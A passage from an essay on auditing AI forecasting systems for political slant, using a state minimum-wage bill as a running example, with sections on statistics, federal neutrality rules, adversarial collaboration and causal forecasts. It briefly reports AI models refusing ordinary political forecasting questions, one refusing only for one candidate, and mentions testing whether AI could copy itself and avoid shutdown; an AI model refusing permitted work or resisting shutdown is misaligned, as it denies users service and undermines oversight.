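Auditors need to run each version many times. With the 20-point scatter that Murphy saw between runs on one question, they would need 128 runs of each version to bring the standard error of the difference down to 2.5 points. They can spread those runs over many pairs of questions, which also shows whether a gap appears across topics or only in one.

A forecasting system also reads reports from organizations with known politics, so auditors should swap the source names on its evidence. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) describes a preregistered study of five chat models and one automated evaluator, with 2,976 ratings. The models rated the strength of short policy arguments from 0 to 1, and Loi changed only the organization named as the source. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument an average of 0.36 when it was attributed to the antiwar group CODEPINK and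 0.64 when it was attributed to College Republicans. It gave a civil-rights argument 0.74 with CODEPINK as the source and 0.72 with College Republicans.

A fixed preference for College Republicans would have produced the same gap on both texts. Loi thinks the more likely cause is a mismatch between the argument and the organization's usual positions, though the study can't isolate that explanation. The study also had no version without a source, so we can't know whether CODEPINK's name lowered the score or College Republicans' name raised it. GPT-4o and the automated evaluator showed little of the effect.

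Loi doesn't think a model should ignore sources altogether. When a reader can't verify a claim, it matters who is making it and what they stand to gain. The wage system might reasonably discount a study of job losses from the restaurant association, but it should then discount a union's study on the same terms. An auditor can check this with four versions, putting each organization's name on a study that finds losses and on one that finds none. If the probability moves much more when the union reports losses than when the association reports none, the system treats the two sides differently.

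### Check that the probabilities add up

The chance of an event and the chance of its opposite must sum to 100%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) tested whether LLMs follow this rule by asking them the two questions separately. A pair of answers failed if it was at least as inconsistent as 50% and 60%, which add up to 110%. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%, where a small gap matters more.

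Since the wage system's forecast is 30%, it should answer 70% when the auditor asks whether employment will *not* be at least 2% lower. If it answers 80% instead, the company could choose between two forecasts by choosing the wording of the question. It could publish 30%, or it could subtract 80 from 100 and publish 20%, which is the supporters' own figure.

Passing this test doesn't rule out slant. If the right probability for the fall is 30%, a system that gives 20% for the fall and 80% for its opposite is consistent, but its error favors the supporters.

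Paleka and colleagues also tested conditional forecasts. If the system gives the bill a 50% chance of passing, and says a fall is 30% likely if it passes, then it should give a 15% chance that both happen. Across the forecasters they tested, failures on this check had a correlation above 0.9 with Brier scores, so the check gives a quick early sign of poor accuracy. It is a poor target, though, because a program they built to adjust forecasts until they were consistent did not make them more accurate.

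### Compare models from different developers

Auditors can also run the same question and evidence through models from several developers, and they should pick models with different reputations. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) provides a good example. It used an LLM to score how partisan news broadcasts were, then tested the robustness of the results by repeating the work with four other models. These included xAI's Grok, which other researchers had described as conservative, and Google's Gemini, which they had found more centrist. If the models give very different answers to the restaurant question, the company's choice of model is itself a reason for suspicion, and the company should publish all the answers.

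Agreement between AI models is weaker evidence of neutrality than it seems. In *Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions*, Ghenis (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and xAI's Grok to forecast economic outcomes in 2025 under Kamala Harris and under Donald Trump. The prompts asked for a scene in which an official reports the figures, and Ghenis ran each prompt 500 times. All three models forecast better results under Harris. GPT-4o's forecast of real GDP per person was $388 higher under Harris, and Grok's was $802 higher. Grok's gaps on poverty and air pollution were also larger. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini refused to answer.

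Even if Grok favored Harris in 2024, that would not have shown that a forecast favoring her was nonpartisan, because LLM developers train their models on much of the same text. *Large Means Left* (2025), which covers statements from a German election, reports that larger models leaned further left and that where a model came from made no significant difference. The paper names training data as the likely cause. *Left Leaning Models* reports similar economic preferences across models.

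If the company averages several models' forecasts, the result will be steadier but will keep any slant the models share. Suppose nine models all put the risk of job losses 10 points too low because they learned from the same articles, and each also has a random error of 15 points. Averaging them would cut the random error to 5 points but leave the shared 10-point error unchanged.

Ghenis's result doesn't prove slant either, since Harris's policies might have produced better figures. Trump won, so nobody can score the forecasts for a Harris presidency. The exercise is also weak evidence about today's models.

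### Measure which way the errors lean

Only outcomes can settle whether a forecaster is politically slanted, so an auditor needs a set of resolved questions. The auditor sorts them into those where a "yes" helps one side's argument and those where it helps the other's. For each question, the auditor subtracts the outcome (1 or 0, as in the Brier score) from the forecast, then averages the differences separately for each group.

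Here is an invented case with ten resolved questions about earlier labor laws.

| Side that a "yes" helps | Forecasts | Outcomes, in the same order | Average forecast | Share that happened | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 80%, 70%, 60%, 50%, 40% | yes, yes, no, no, no | 60% | 40% | +20 points |
| Opponents | 50%, 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | yes, yes, no, no, no | 30% | 40% | −10 points |

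The system's forecasts were 20 points too high for outcomes that helped supporters and 10 points too low for outcomes that helped opponents. Counting the second error as negative, half the difference between the two, (20 + 10)/2, is a 15-point slant toward supporters. Half their sum, (20 − 10)/2, is a 5-point general tendency to forecast too high. An auditor who looked only at the first group would have mistaken some of that tendency for political slant.

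Ten questions are far too few to support an accusation of slant. The typical gap between a forecast and a yes-or-no outcome is the square root of the Brier score, about 0.4 here. Dividing that by the square root of ten gives a standard error of 13 points for the slant, so a neutral forecaster would show a slant of 15 points or more, in either direction, about a quarter of the time.

The usual standard in statistics is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. For a slant of *s*, the number of questions required, split evenly between the two groups, is

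*N* = 7.85 × 0.16 / *s*²

Here 0.16 is the Brier score. It takes about 130 questions to detect a slant of 10 points, 500 for 5 points and 3,100 for 2 points. A 5-point slant toward the supporters would mean that the company published 30% when it should have published 35%. These numbers assume that the questions are independent. But one recession can decide dozens of questions about jobs, so a real audit needs more questions, from different years and subjects.

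Some LLMs give probabilities too close to 50%, which can also look like slant. If the outcomes that help supporters are mostly unlikely, such a model will overstate their probabilities for nonpolitical reasons. Auditors can reduce this effect by choosing thresholds that make each side's outcomes about as likely as not, and by comparing the two groups of outcomes at similar probabilities.

### Slant that researchers have measured

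In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) ran something close to this test on published economics. They started with 10,490 findings from leading journals about whether one thing raised or lowered another. Four LLMs that couldn't see the results judged what a supporter of government intervention and a supporter of free markets would each expect. The paper's example of a disagreement is whether raising the minimum wage increases or reduces jobs. In 878 contested cases, the published result matched one side's expectation, the interventionist's in 507 and the free-marketeer's in 371.

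The researchers then had 20 models predict the results. The models were right 70.3% of the time when the interventionist expectation was correct and 59.8% of the time when the market expectation was correct. Seventeen of the 20 were more accurate in the first case, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were slightly more accurate in the second. The gap was 20 points in healthcare and 1 point in trade, with labor in between. The overall gap was still 9.5 points after the researchers matched the two groups for difficulty.

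Those accuracy figures make the slant look bigger than it is. Interventionists were right in 57.7% of the cases. A model that sided with them at random 57.7% of the time would be right on 57.7% of the cases they won and 42.3% of the cases they lost, a gap of 15 points, without overstating either side's case. The models sided with the interventionists 59.5% of the time, less than 2 points too often. Lee and colleagues' own measure of the direction of errors gives a similar result. For models that companies keep private, errors favoring the interventionist side exceeded errors favoring the market side by an average of 2.3% of all errors, or about six findings out of 878. For models with downloadable weights, the excess was 7.3%.

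Opponents of the wage bill would suspect a small lean toward the interventionist side, but a lean that small wouldn't come close to explaining the gap between 30% and their own 60%. Opponents who think academic economists lean left could also object that the answer key comes from those economists' journals. Using official job counts instead would avoid that objection.

*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) found much larger errors. It compared five national polls with daily answers collected during the 2024 campaign, in which LLMs predicted the shares of voters who would call each candidate favorable or unfavorable in exit polls. All nine setups that could be scored overstated Harris's favorability. The median prediction was about 60%, some 10 to 15 points above the polls, and two of OpenAI's models went above 80%. Errors for Trump were smaller and went in both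 directions. Giving a model web search didn't reliably help, even though the polls were public.

These were 2024 models answering a single prompt, and a modern system with several models and a research stage may do much better. But the study shows that a model can make one-sided errors even when it can look up the facts. Claude 3 Haiku also refused the question about Harris but answered the one about Trump, so an audit should count refusals for each side separately.

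### Federal rules on neutral AI

The US government has begun to write political neutrality into its contracts. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires agencies to buy only LLMs that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

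The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into purchasing rules that December. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires new LLM contracts to include terms on both principles, and it gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their procedures. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it. Vendors must supply their usage policy, a summary document about the model or system, user guides and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as paired political prompts, but they don't have to, so the memo is weaker than the mandate to measure political bias that early press coverage described. In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticized the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

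Two agencies acted on neutrality in October 2026. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon memo of October 20 calls compliance mandatory and gives purchasing staff standard contract language. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, softened its wording after objections from Microsoft, Nvidia and others. Its new clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and asks for "reasonable efforts" toward accurate and objective answers, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). But the government may run its own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time. The clause took effect on October 19, and a formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language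 of AI Contract Clause*.

The government running these tests is a party to the political dispute. Trump's order gives diversity, equity and inclusion programs as its example of an ideological dogma, and the GSA clause lets the government add whatever test factors it chooses. Democrats have good reason to discount a clean result from this administration, as Republicans would if a Democratic administration ran the tests. The rules also concern how a model answers prompts, and a system could pass every paired-prompt test while consistently overestimating or underestimating job losses.

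### Rival auditors and rival systems

Lukas Finnveden suggests two ways to avoid relying on a partisan tester in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), a Forethought essay on how AI could improve what society knows. Organizations with different political affiliations could all verify one central system, or each could train its own truth-seeking AI so that people could see whether the answers converge. The aim is for as many people as possible to trust at least one technically capable institution that has checked the AI.

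For the wage forecast, the first version of the audit would have the restaurant association appoint one auditor and the union another. Both would get the prompts, model versions, search filters and the rule for combining runs, and could run the system themselves. OMB's optional list, which covers system instructions, content filters and changes made by resellers, is a useful checklist. Before seeing any forecast, the auditors would set the pass mark, sort the test questions by which side a "yes" helps, and drop those they can't agree on. With 500 questions, the estimated slant would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Each auditor would then publish a separate report.

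Alexander paid $8 for one forecast. At that price, 500 forecasts would cost $4,000, so most of the expense would be the auditors' time. Shared training data does little harm here, because the forecasts are scored against what happened. The hard part is finding 500 resolved policy questions whose answers the models haven't already read.

Finnveden's other version runs into both problems. Neither the union nor the restaurant association could afford to train a leading model from scratch. They could adapt existing models and choose their own instructions and search tools, but the two systems would inherit much of the same training data, so agreement between them would be weak evidence of neutrality. Agreement would still have some value. If the opponents' own system gave a 30% forecast, they couldn't blame the company for tilting it and would have to argue that the slant was in the training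 data.

The two systems might also disagree, with the supporters' system forecasting 20% and the opponents' 55%. The auditors could then give each system the pages the other had found. If the forecasts swap, the difference comes from the search. If they don't change, it comes from the models or their instructions. Neither result shows which system is slanted. Finding that out requires running the test of errors on both systems, and until there are enough outcomes for that test, legislators would have two competing numbers, much as they did before.

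Each side would also be tempted to adjust its system until it produced a welcome figure. Finnveden notes that people are more willing to invest in a new method while they expect it to support what they already believe, and may oppose it once they learn that it won't. Both auditors should therefore sign up before anyone asks either system about restaurant jobs.

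## Agree on the questions with people who expect you to be wrong

Auditors from both camps can check the company's system for slant, but the company still chose the question. An opponent could complain that a 1.5% fall in restaurant jobs, about 4,300 jobs in a state the size of New Jersey, would count as no fall. A supporter could complain that the question covers lost jobs but not higher pay. The company can prevent both complaints by writing the question with the people most likely to make them.

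In what scientists call adversarial collaboration, people who disagree settle in advance which evidence would count for each side, then work together to gather it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method as an alternative to trading critiques in journals. One early case, published in 2001, concerned the conjunction effect, a tendency to judge a detailed description (a bank teller who is a feminist) more likely than a broader one that includes it (a bank teller). Ralph Hertwig thought the error would largely vanish if people estimated how many women in a group fit each description, and Kahneman expected it to persist. They tested their predictions together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as a neutral arbiter whom both accepted.

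Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. Most rated the result above their other work, and 27 would do it again, though nine of them only under particular conditions. Only about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, while 24% reported no shift and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Nobody thought the results had favored the opponent, and five complained that their opponent had moved too little. Everyone who replied came from a project that reached or neared publication, so adversarial collaborations overall probably go less well than these did.

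Replication Index's *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026) is harsher, arguing that these projects are rarely decisive and tend to end in a call for more research. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity*, Bowes (2025) worked with opponents to study whether the political right is slower than the left to change its beliefs when the evidence changes. The paper's two studies had 6,181 participants. An earlier version had the subtitle "The Answer Depends on the Question".

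Forecasts avoid part of this problem because resolution criteria give each question a definite answer, whereas two camps can argue for years about what an experiment means.

### A procedure for the wage dispute

The company can pay for the work, but someone else should run it.

1. Recruit people whom each camp recognizes as its own. The restaurant association and the restaurant workers' union could each name five. Isch and colleagues' participants advised choosing opponents who are curious and respectful, which can conflict with choosing people the camp will believe. If the leading advocates refuse, their close colleagues can stand in. The company should also ask what each person loses by being wrong. In an interview with Edge, Tetlock described a commentator who knew that Mitt Romney's presidential campaign was losing but hid it to cheer up his own side.

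2. Have each camp write out the other's case until the other accepts it. Opponents might have to explain why higher pay could reduce staff turnover and so save restaurants money. Supporters might have to explain why a business with thin margins would replace cashiers with ordering screens.

3. Search for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would move the two camps towards each other. Participants should suggest many, make a quick forecast on each and spend real time only on the best.

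4. Agree on the wording and the data source. The camps could settle the question on the revised job counts and name a substitute in case the Bureau of Labor Statistics drops the series.

5. Choose an arbiter whom both camps trust to settle disputes over wording and, later, to declare the outcome. The arbiters whom Isch and colleagues questioned also paused heated meetings, negotiated with the two sides in separate email threads and chased people who missed deadlines. The company can't be the arbiter, because its own forecast is at stake.

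6. Have everyone forecast separately and send the number to the arbiter before seeing anyone else's. The company should submit its system's 30% in the same way.

7. Exchange reasons, in writing and in conversations between pairs of opponents.

8. Forecast again, and have each person record what changed their number. Otherwise the camps can't tell whether an argument or a news story did it.

9. Publish a joint statement with the agreed questions, both rounds of forecasts and the points still in dispute. All participants should promise at the start to publish it whatever it shows. They should also deposit the questions with a third party, and they may want to bind themselves to act on the result.

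### Two trials on a harder dispute

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together people who disagree about whether AI will destroy humanity. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast threats that included AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The organizers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, but neither group persuaded the other much. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, against 0.38% for the median superforecaster.

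By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both also underestimated AI progress and overestimated improvements in climate technology. For example, superforecasters had expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts in 2030, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. After three years, outsiders still had little reason from these results to prefer either group's view of extinction.

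Some readers of the tournament's results thought the superforecasters had never properly considered the case for AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a follow-up in April and May 2023 that tested this with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly. The participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the organizers defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

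| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 experts | 11 AI safety and generalist researchers |
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Median forecast at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |

Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group. They summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes, usually with a moderator. The organizers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them, and developed a few of the most promising into questions that took about an hour each.

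The groups learned to summarize each other's arguments well, which suggests that misunderstanding wasn't the main cause of the disagreement. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six credited new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. The small convergence was therefore only partly due to the discussions.

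One of the best cruxes was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 points to 21.5, about 5%. Most of the other useful cruxes mattered to only one group. The concerned group cared most about progress in making AI safe, while skeptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Each group would also learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds, which is a good reason to recruit people the camps respect.

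The groups agreed on more than their headline numbers suggest. The median skeptic put the chance of severe harm from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the median concerned participant put it at 40%, on a broader definition that included very low human well-being. Much of the dispute was about timing. Skeptics expected that around 2450 AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the concerned group expected this around 2045.

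This was one small study of a question that won't resolve for decades. The wage question resolves in 2029, and both camps can study earlier increases in other states, so they may find better cruxes. But they may also disagree about what those increases did, as economists do about California's.

### How much a crux can close

Suppose a neighboring state raised its minimum wage from $12 to $14 in January 2027. The camps propose a crux: will that state's restaurant employment be at least 2% lower in September 2027 than a year earlier? The answer should be known before their own legislature votes. Opponents think a drop that large is 50% likely, and supporters think it is 20% likely. Each camp then says how the answer would change its forecast for its own state if the bill passes.

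| Forecast of a 2% fall if the bill passes | Supporters | Opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| If the neighbor's employment falls by 2% | 36% | 70% | 34 points |
| If it doesn't | 16% | 50% | 34 points |

The gap narrows by 6 points either way, or 15%, which is three times as much as the METR question achieved. The 6 points are the camps' disagreement about the crux (30 points) multiplied by how far its answer would move each of them (20 points). To close the whole 40-point gap, they would have to disagree about the crux by, for example, 80 points and each move by 50. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives a reason nobody is likely to find such a question, which is that people who had one would already disagree less.

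Each camp will nevertheless expect the crux to support its view. Opponents, who think a fall next door is 50% likely, should expect supporters to move from 20% to 26% on average. Supporters, who think it is 20% likely, should expect opponents to move from 60% to 54%. *How People Think Others Update Beliefs* (Agranov and Detkova, 2026) reports experiments in which people expected new evidence to move others closer to what they themselves already believed. This expectation may make both camps easier to recruit, but it also makes them likely to feel cheated when the other side barely moves. If they exchange the figures in the table beforehand, they will know how little movement to expect.

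### What one result can settle

Suppose the bill passes. Its opponents had given a 60% chance that employment would fall by 2% or more by December 2028, and its supporters had given 20%. If employment falls that much, the result shifts the odds between the two views by a factor of 3 toward the opponents. If it doesn't, the odds shift by a factor of 2 toward the supporters, who had given that outcome an 80% chance against the opponents' 40%. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) proposes that rival schools of thought negotiate bets like this in advance, with their reputations at stake.

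The effect on any one person depends on how sure they were beforehand. For simplicity, the table assumes that one of the two camps must be right.

| Person | Belief that opponents are right, before the result | After a fall of 2% or more | After no such fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed supporter | 5% | 14% | 3% |
| Undecided legislator | 50% | 75% | 33% |
| Committed opponent | 95% | 98% | 90% |

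The result matters to the undecided legislator, but the committed supporter and opponent keep their positions even though both have updated correctly. If the committed supporter is wrong, they would need about eight independent results like this one to reach even odds, and about twice as many to become 95% sure of the opposite view. A committed opponent who is wrong would need slightly more. One state's restaurants can't supply that many independent results, so the camps should agree on a set of questions covering several states, industries and years.

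### Excuses after a miss

People who make a wrong forecast can also refuse to update at all. Tetlock catalogued how political experts did this, and *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) describes two of their defenses. In the "close-call counterfactual" defense, the forecaster argues that the event almost happened, and in the "off-on-timing" defense, that it will happen eventually. Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, describes others. The table applies five of these defenses to the wage dispute.

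| Defense | What a camp might argue in 2029 | What the camps can agree beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| It almost happened | Opponents: "Employment fell 1.9%, so we were nearly right." | Forecasts for falls of 1%, 2% and 3% |
| It will happen later | Opponents: "Restaurants are still adjusting." | A date after which they will stop expecting the fall |
| Something else intervened | Supporters: "The recession did it." | Separate forecasts with and without a recession, and a definition of one |
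| The conditions weren't met | Supporters: "Half the state's restaurants got an exemption." | What counts as the law taking effect |
| The unlikely thing happened | Supporters: "We said 20%, and 20% isn't zero." | Many more questions |

Any of these excuses can be true. Recessions cut restaurant jobs, and events that a good forecaster gives a 20% chance should happen about one time in five. But each camp will accept an excuse from its own side and reject the same one from the other. Agreeing on the terms in advance, when neither camp knows which excuse it will need, makes this double standard harder to apply.

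Vague language protects forecasters even better than excuses do. *Forecasting tournaments* notes that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, depending on context, and that "all else equal" never holds outside the laboratory. An opponent who told legislators that the bill "could devastate" restaurants has not made a forecast that anyone can score. The company's first useful result from the collaboration may be a numerical forecast from each camp.

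### Forecasters and readers

Taking part may change people even if the gap between the camps stays wide. Harford's *Why good forecasters become better people* (2018) describes an experiment that Mellers, Tetlock and Hal Arkes published in 2019. They randomly assigned volunteers to a forecasting tournament or a control group that made no forecasts. One question was whether President Trump would announce in his administration's first 100 days that the United States was leaving the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement. By the end, the forecasters held more moderate views on a range of policies and were less inclined to see the other side as full of extremists. The tournament was long, lasting two years according to Good Judgment, a forecasting company that Tetlock co-founded.

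Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018) quotes the three psychologists' explanation that tournaments make people humbler about their knowledge, as do other exercises such as exploring another perspective or justifying a view to an audience whose opinions are hard to guess. People who only read a finished forecast do none of this, so there is little reason to expect the same effect on them.

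Even active participation can have only a small effect. Cerf, Matz and Maciver, in *Participating in a climate prediction market can increase concern about global warming*, had people bet on climate events for several weeks. Their first study recruited 143 firm believers and skeptics, and betting made no overall difference to their concern about climate change. Those who won more bets became more worried, and those who did badly became less worried. In a second study, with 664 less polarized people, 35 days of climate bets raised concern by 0.08 standard deviations compared with a group that bet on sports and entertainment.

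Seeing opponents' forecasts doesn't seem to help by itself either. In Chen's (2023) *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments*, 518 people made forecasts about the climate, the economy and war, then read forecasts and reasons that supposedly came from five teammates. Some saw similar views and others saw diverse ones. The diverse views made no difference to accuracy, but people who saw them revised their own forecasts less often and rated conservatives less warmly than the others did. *Predicting progress* also reports no benefit to accuracy in a three-year tournament with 520 people, apparently the same project.

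The closest test of people who only read forecasts is Christensen's *How Does Uncertainty Affect Voters' Preferences?*, which showed 5,888 Americans forecasts of how three policies would affect jobs. One policy was a rise in the minimum wage to $10.10. Some people read a forecast from nonpartisan experts of how it would change unemployment among people with little education, and others read the same forecast from Republican and Democratic representatives. Across the three policies, the forecasts changed people's beliefs about the effects and their support, but Christensen reports null findings for the minimum wage. The forecasts also didn't change people's broader views about the role of government, which strongly predicted their support for the raise. Mellers, Tetlock and Arkes's result therefore shouldn't lead the company to expect that publishing a forecast will make its readers more moderate.

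Readers may respond more to how the participants' views changed. *Are voters influenced by the results of a consensus conference?* reports five studies in which people learned how a group of citizens had changed its mind after discussing a policy, but learned nothing new about the policy itself. These readers' opinions shifted on several of the policies. The joint statement should therefore tell readers whose views changed, by how much and why, even if they hardly changed at all.

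### What an AI system can add

Language models can do much of the preparatory work. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues tried this in a scientific dispute and published the results in June 2026 as *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. The two camps disagreed about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display, and whether they do so more when the faces belong to a minority in their own community. Language models extracted each camp's claims from the debate, organized them and drafted experiments to test the main disagreements. The researchers refined the drafts and ran two preregistered experiments, which found that people did overestimate more when the faces belonged to a minority in their own community. The two camps' confidence in the key hypotheses then converged. Mellers and colleagues didn't compare the method with an ordinary adversarial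 collaboration, so the camps might have converged without AI.

In the wage dispute, a model could read the testimony on the bill and propose 250 cruxes in an afternoon. But it can't identify which ones would change minds in the two camps, because that depends on what real supporters and opponents believe, and the models in Feroz and Kunst's experiment simulated real conservatives poorly.

A model can also argue each side. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) found that people with strong prior beliefs judged disputed factual claims better after two AI systems argued opposite sides than after a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was right only half the time. Those claims already had answers, though, and nobody can yet check an argument about jobs in 2028. The camps could still use the method to find gaps in their own cases before they meet.

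To draft the joint statement, the organizers could use something like the Habermas Machine, an AI model that turns individual opinions into a group statement and revises it after criticism. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* reports that British participants preferred its statements to human-written ones 56% of the time. The AI's statements were clearer and presented the majority's position better, but they didn't include the minority's position any better, so each camp should be able to veto the text that describes its own view.

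The arbiter should be a person whom both camps trust. Mellers and colleagues suggest that an AI can serve as an impartial observer and make the process seem fairer, but people don't always see AI as impartial. In an experiment on health conspiracy theories, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* found that people who believed they were talking to an AI rated the conversation about half a standard deviation less neutral than people who believed they were talking to a human. Replication Index suggests that AI could declare the winner of a scientific debate, but in the wage dispute the job count and the Brier score already determine the winner.

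The company's system can also take part as a forecaster. The arbiter should reveal its 30% forecast only after everyone else has submitted a first forecast, because people might otherwise drift towards it or react against it. The system then reads the camps' reasons and forecasts again under the same rules. If the opponents' evidence moves its forecast from 30% to 38%, the joint statement should give both numbers and identify the evidence, even if the company's client would prefer the lower number.

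## Forecast a policy's effects when only one path will be observed

Even if both camps accept the wording of every question, only one of the system's two forecasts (30% if the bill passes, 20% if it fails) can be scored. Suppose a rival system gives 30% in both cases, meaning that the law makes no difference. If the bill passes, the two systems will get the same Brier score whatever happens to employment, even though they disagree about whether the law has an effect.

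Because only one path will be observed, a hostile reader can always explain away the result. If a state passes a bill and employment falls, supporters can say it would have fallen anyway. If employment holds up, opponents can say it would have grown without the law. No one can refute either claim with the state's job count alone. Ghenis faced the same problem in *Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions*, and knew of no study that had tested LLMs' accuracy on forecasts tied to an election result.

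A long record of scored forecasts doesn't solve the problem, because a system can be right on average about outcomes in states that pass a law and in states that reject it, and still be wrong about the law's effects.

### When calibrated forecasts mislead about cause

Imagine 100 states whose legislatures are each considering the same bill to raise the minimum wage. Fifty states have a strong economy and 50 a weak one. Such bills pass more easily in good times, so 80% of the strong states pass it and only 20% of the weak ones do. Without the law, the risk of a 2% fall in restaurant jobs is 10% in a strong economy and 30% in a weak one. The law raises that risk by 10 percentage points in both.

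| | Strong economy | Weak economy | All states |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that pass the bill | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Risk with the law | 20% | 40% | |
| Expected number with a 2% fall | 8 | 4 | 12 (24%) |
| States that reject the bill | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Risk without the law | 10% | 30% | |
| Expected number with a 2% fall | 1 | 12 | 13 (26%) |

A forecaster who knew all this would give a 24% chance of the fall if a bill passes and 26% if it doesn't. Both figures would match the outcomes, so the forecaster would be perfectly calibrated, but readers would wrongly conclude that the law protects jobs a little. The law's real effect is the difference between all 100 states having it and none having it. If all of them had it, 10 of the 50 strong states (20%) and 20 of the 50 weak ones (40%) would see the fall, which is 30% overall. If none did, 5 strong states and 15 weak ones would, which is 20%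 overall, so the law raises the risk by 10 percentage points.

The 24% is a conditional probability, the chance of a fall given that a state has passed the bill, written P(fall | law). The 30% is a causal probability, the chance of a fall if someone imposed the law on a state picked at random, written P(fall | do(law)). The two differ here because states with strong economies are more likely to pass the bill. The economy is strong in 80% of the states that pass it and 20% of those that reject it, a difference of 60 points, and a strong economy lowers the risk by 20 points. Stronger economies therefore lower the risk in states that pass the bill by 0.6 × 20 = 12 points relative to states that reject it, which is more than the 10 points the law adds.

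Legislators need the causal probabilities because they are choosing whether to have the law. The company's 30% and 20% happen to be causal, but "if the bill passes" can also describe conditional probabilities. If these figures were conditional in an economy like this one, the law's true effect would be 22 points rather than 10, so the company has to say which kind it is publishing.

In real data, the error can go the other way. *Credible research designs for minimum wage studies*, from the Washington research group Equitable Growth, argues that states with high minimum wages were having employment problems before their increases took effect. A simple comparison with other states would make those increases look more harmful than they were.

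A partial remedy is to ask for four forecasts, with and without the law in a strong economy and in a weak one. Weighting the two economies equally gives 30% with the law and 20% without it. The camps have to define a strong economy using figures from before the vote, which the law can't have influenced. The method corrects only for causes that somebody listed, and an opponent can always name another.

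### Decision markets and the order of events

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has dealt with the same problem since 1999, when he proposed using betting markets to advise on decisions. One market would take bets on restaurant jobs and refund them if the bill failed, and a second would take the same bets and refund them if it passed. Legislators would compare the two prices. Hanson calls government by such markets "futarchy". In the invented economy, contracts paying $1 if employment falls would trade at 24 cents in the market for a passed bill and 26 cents in the other, so a legislature that wanted to protect jobs would pass a law that destroys them.

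Hanson's slides for *Conditional Markets* list "decision selection bias" first among the potential problems. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, thinks this bias undermines the whole idea. One of Dynomight's examples is a market on nuclear war if the United States enforces a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would consider both the danger of the no-fly zone itself and what else a president willing to order one might do.

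The decision can reveal information even if the legislature promises to follow the prices. Dynomight illustrates this with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organizers flip the coin with the higher price, pay $1 for heads, and refund bets on the other coin. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for a bet on coin B. The bet pays if B always lands heads, and if B always lands tails, other traders may find out and push its price down, so the trader gets a refund.

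Someone set up this game on Manifold, a prediction platform, and traders soon bid coin B up to 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. For the same reason, a risky reform can look better than it is. Bets on it count only if later news is good enough for the reform to go ahead.

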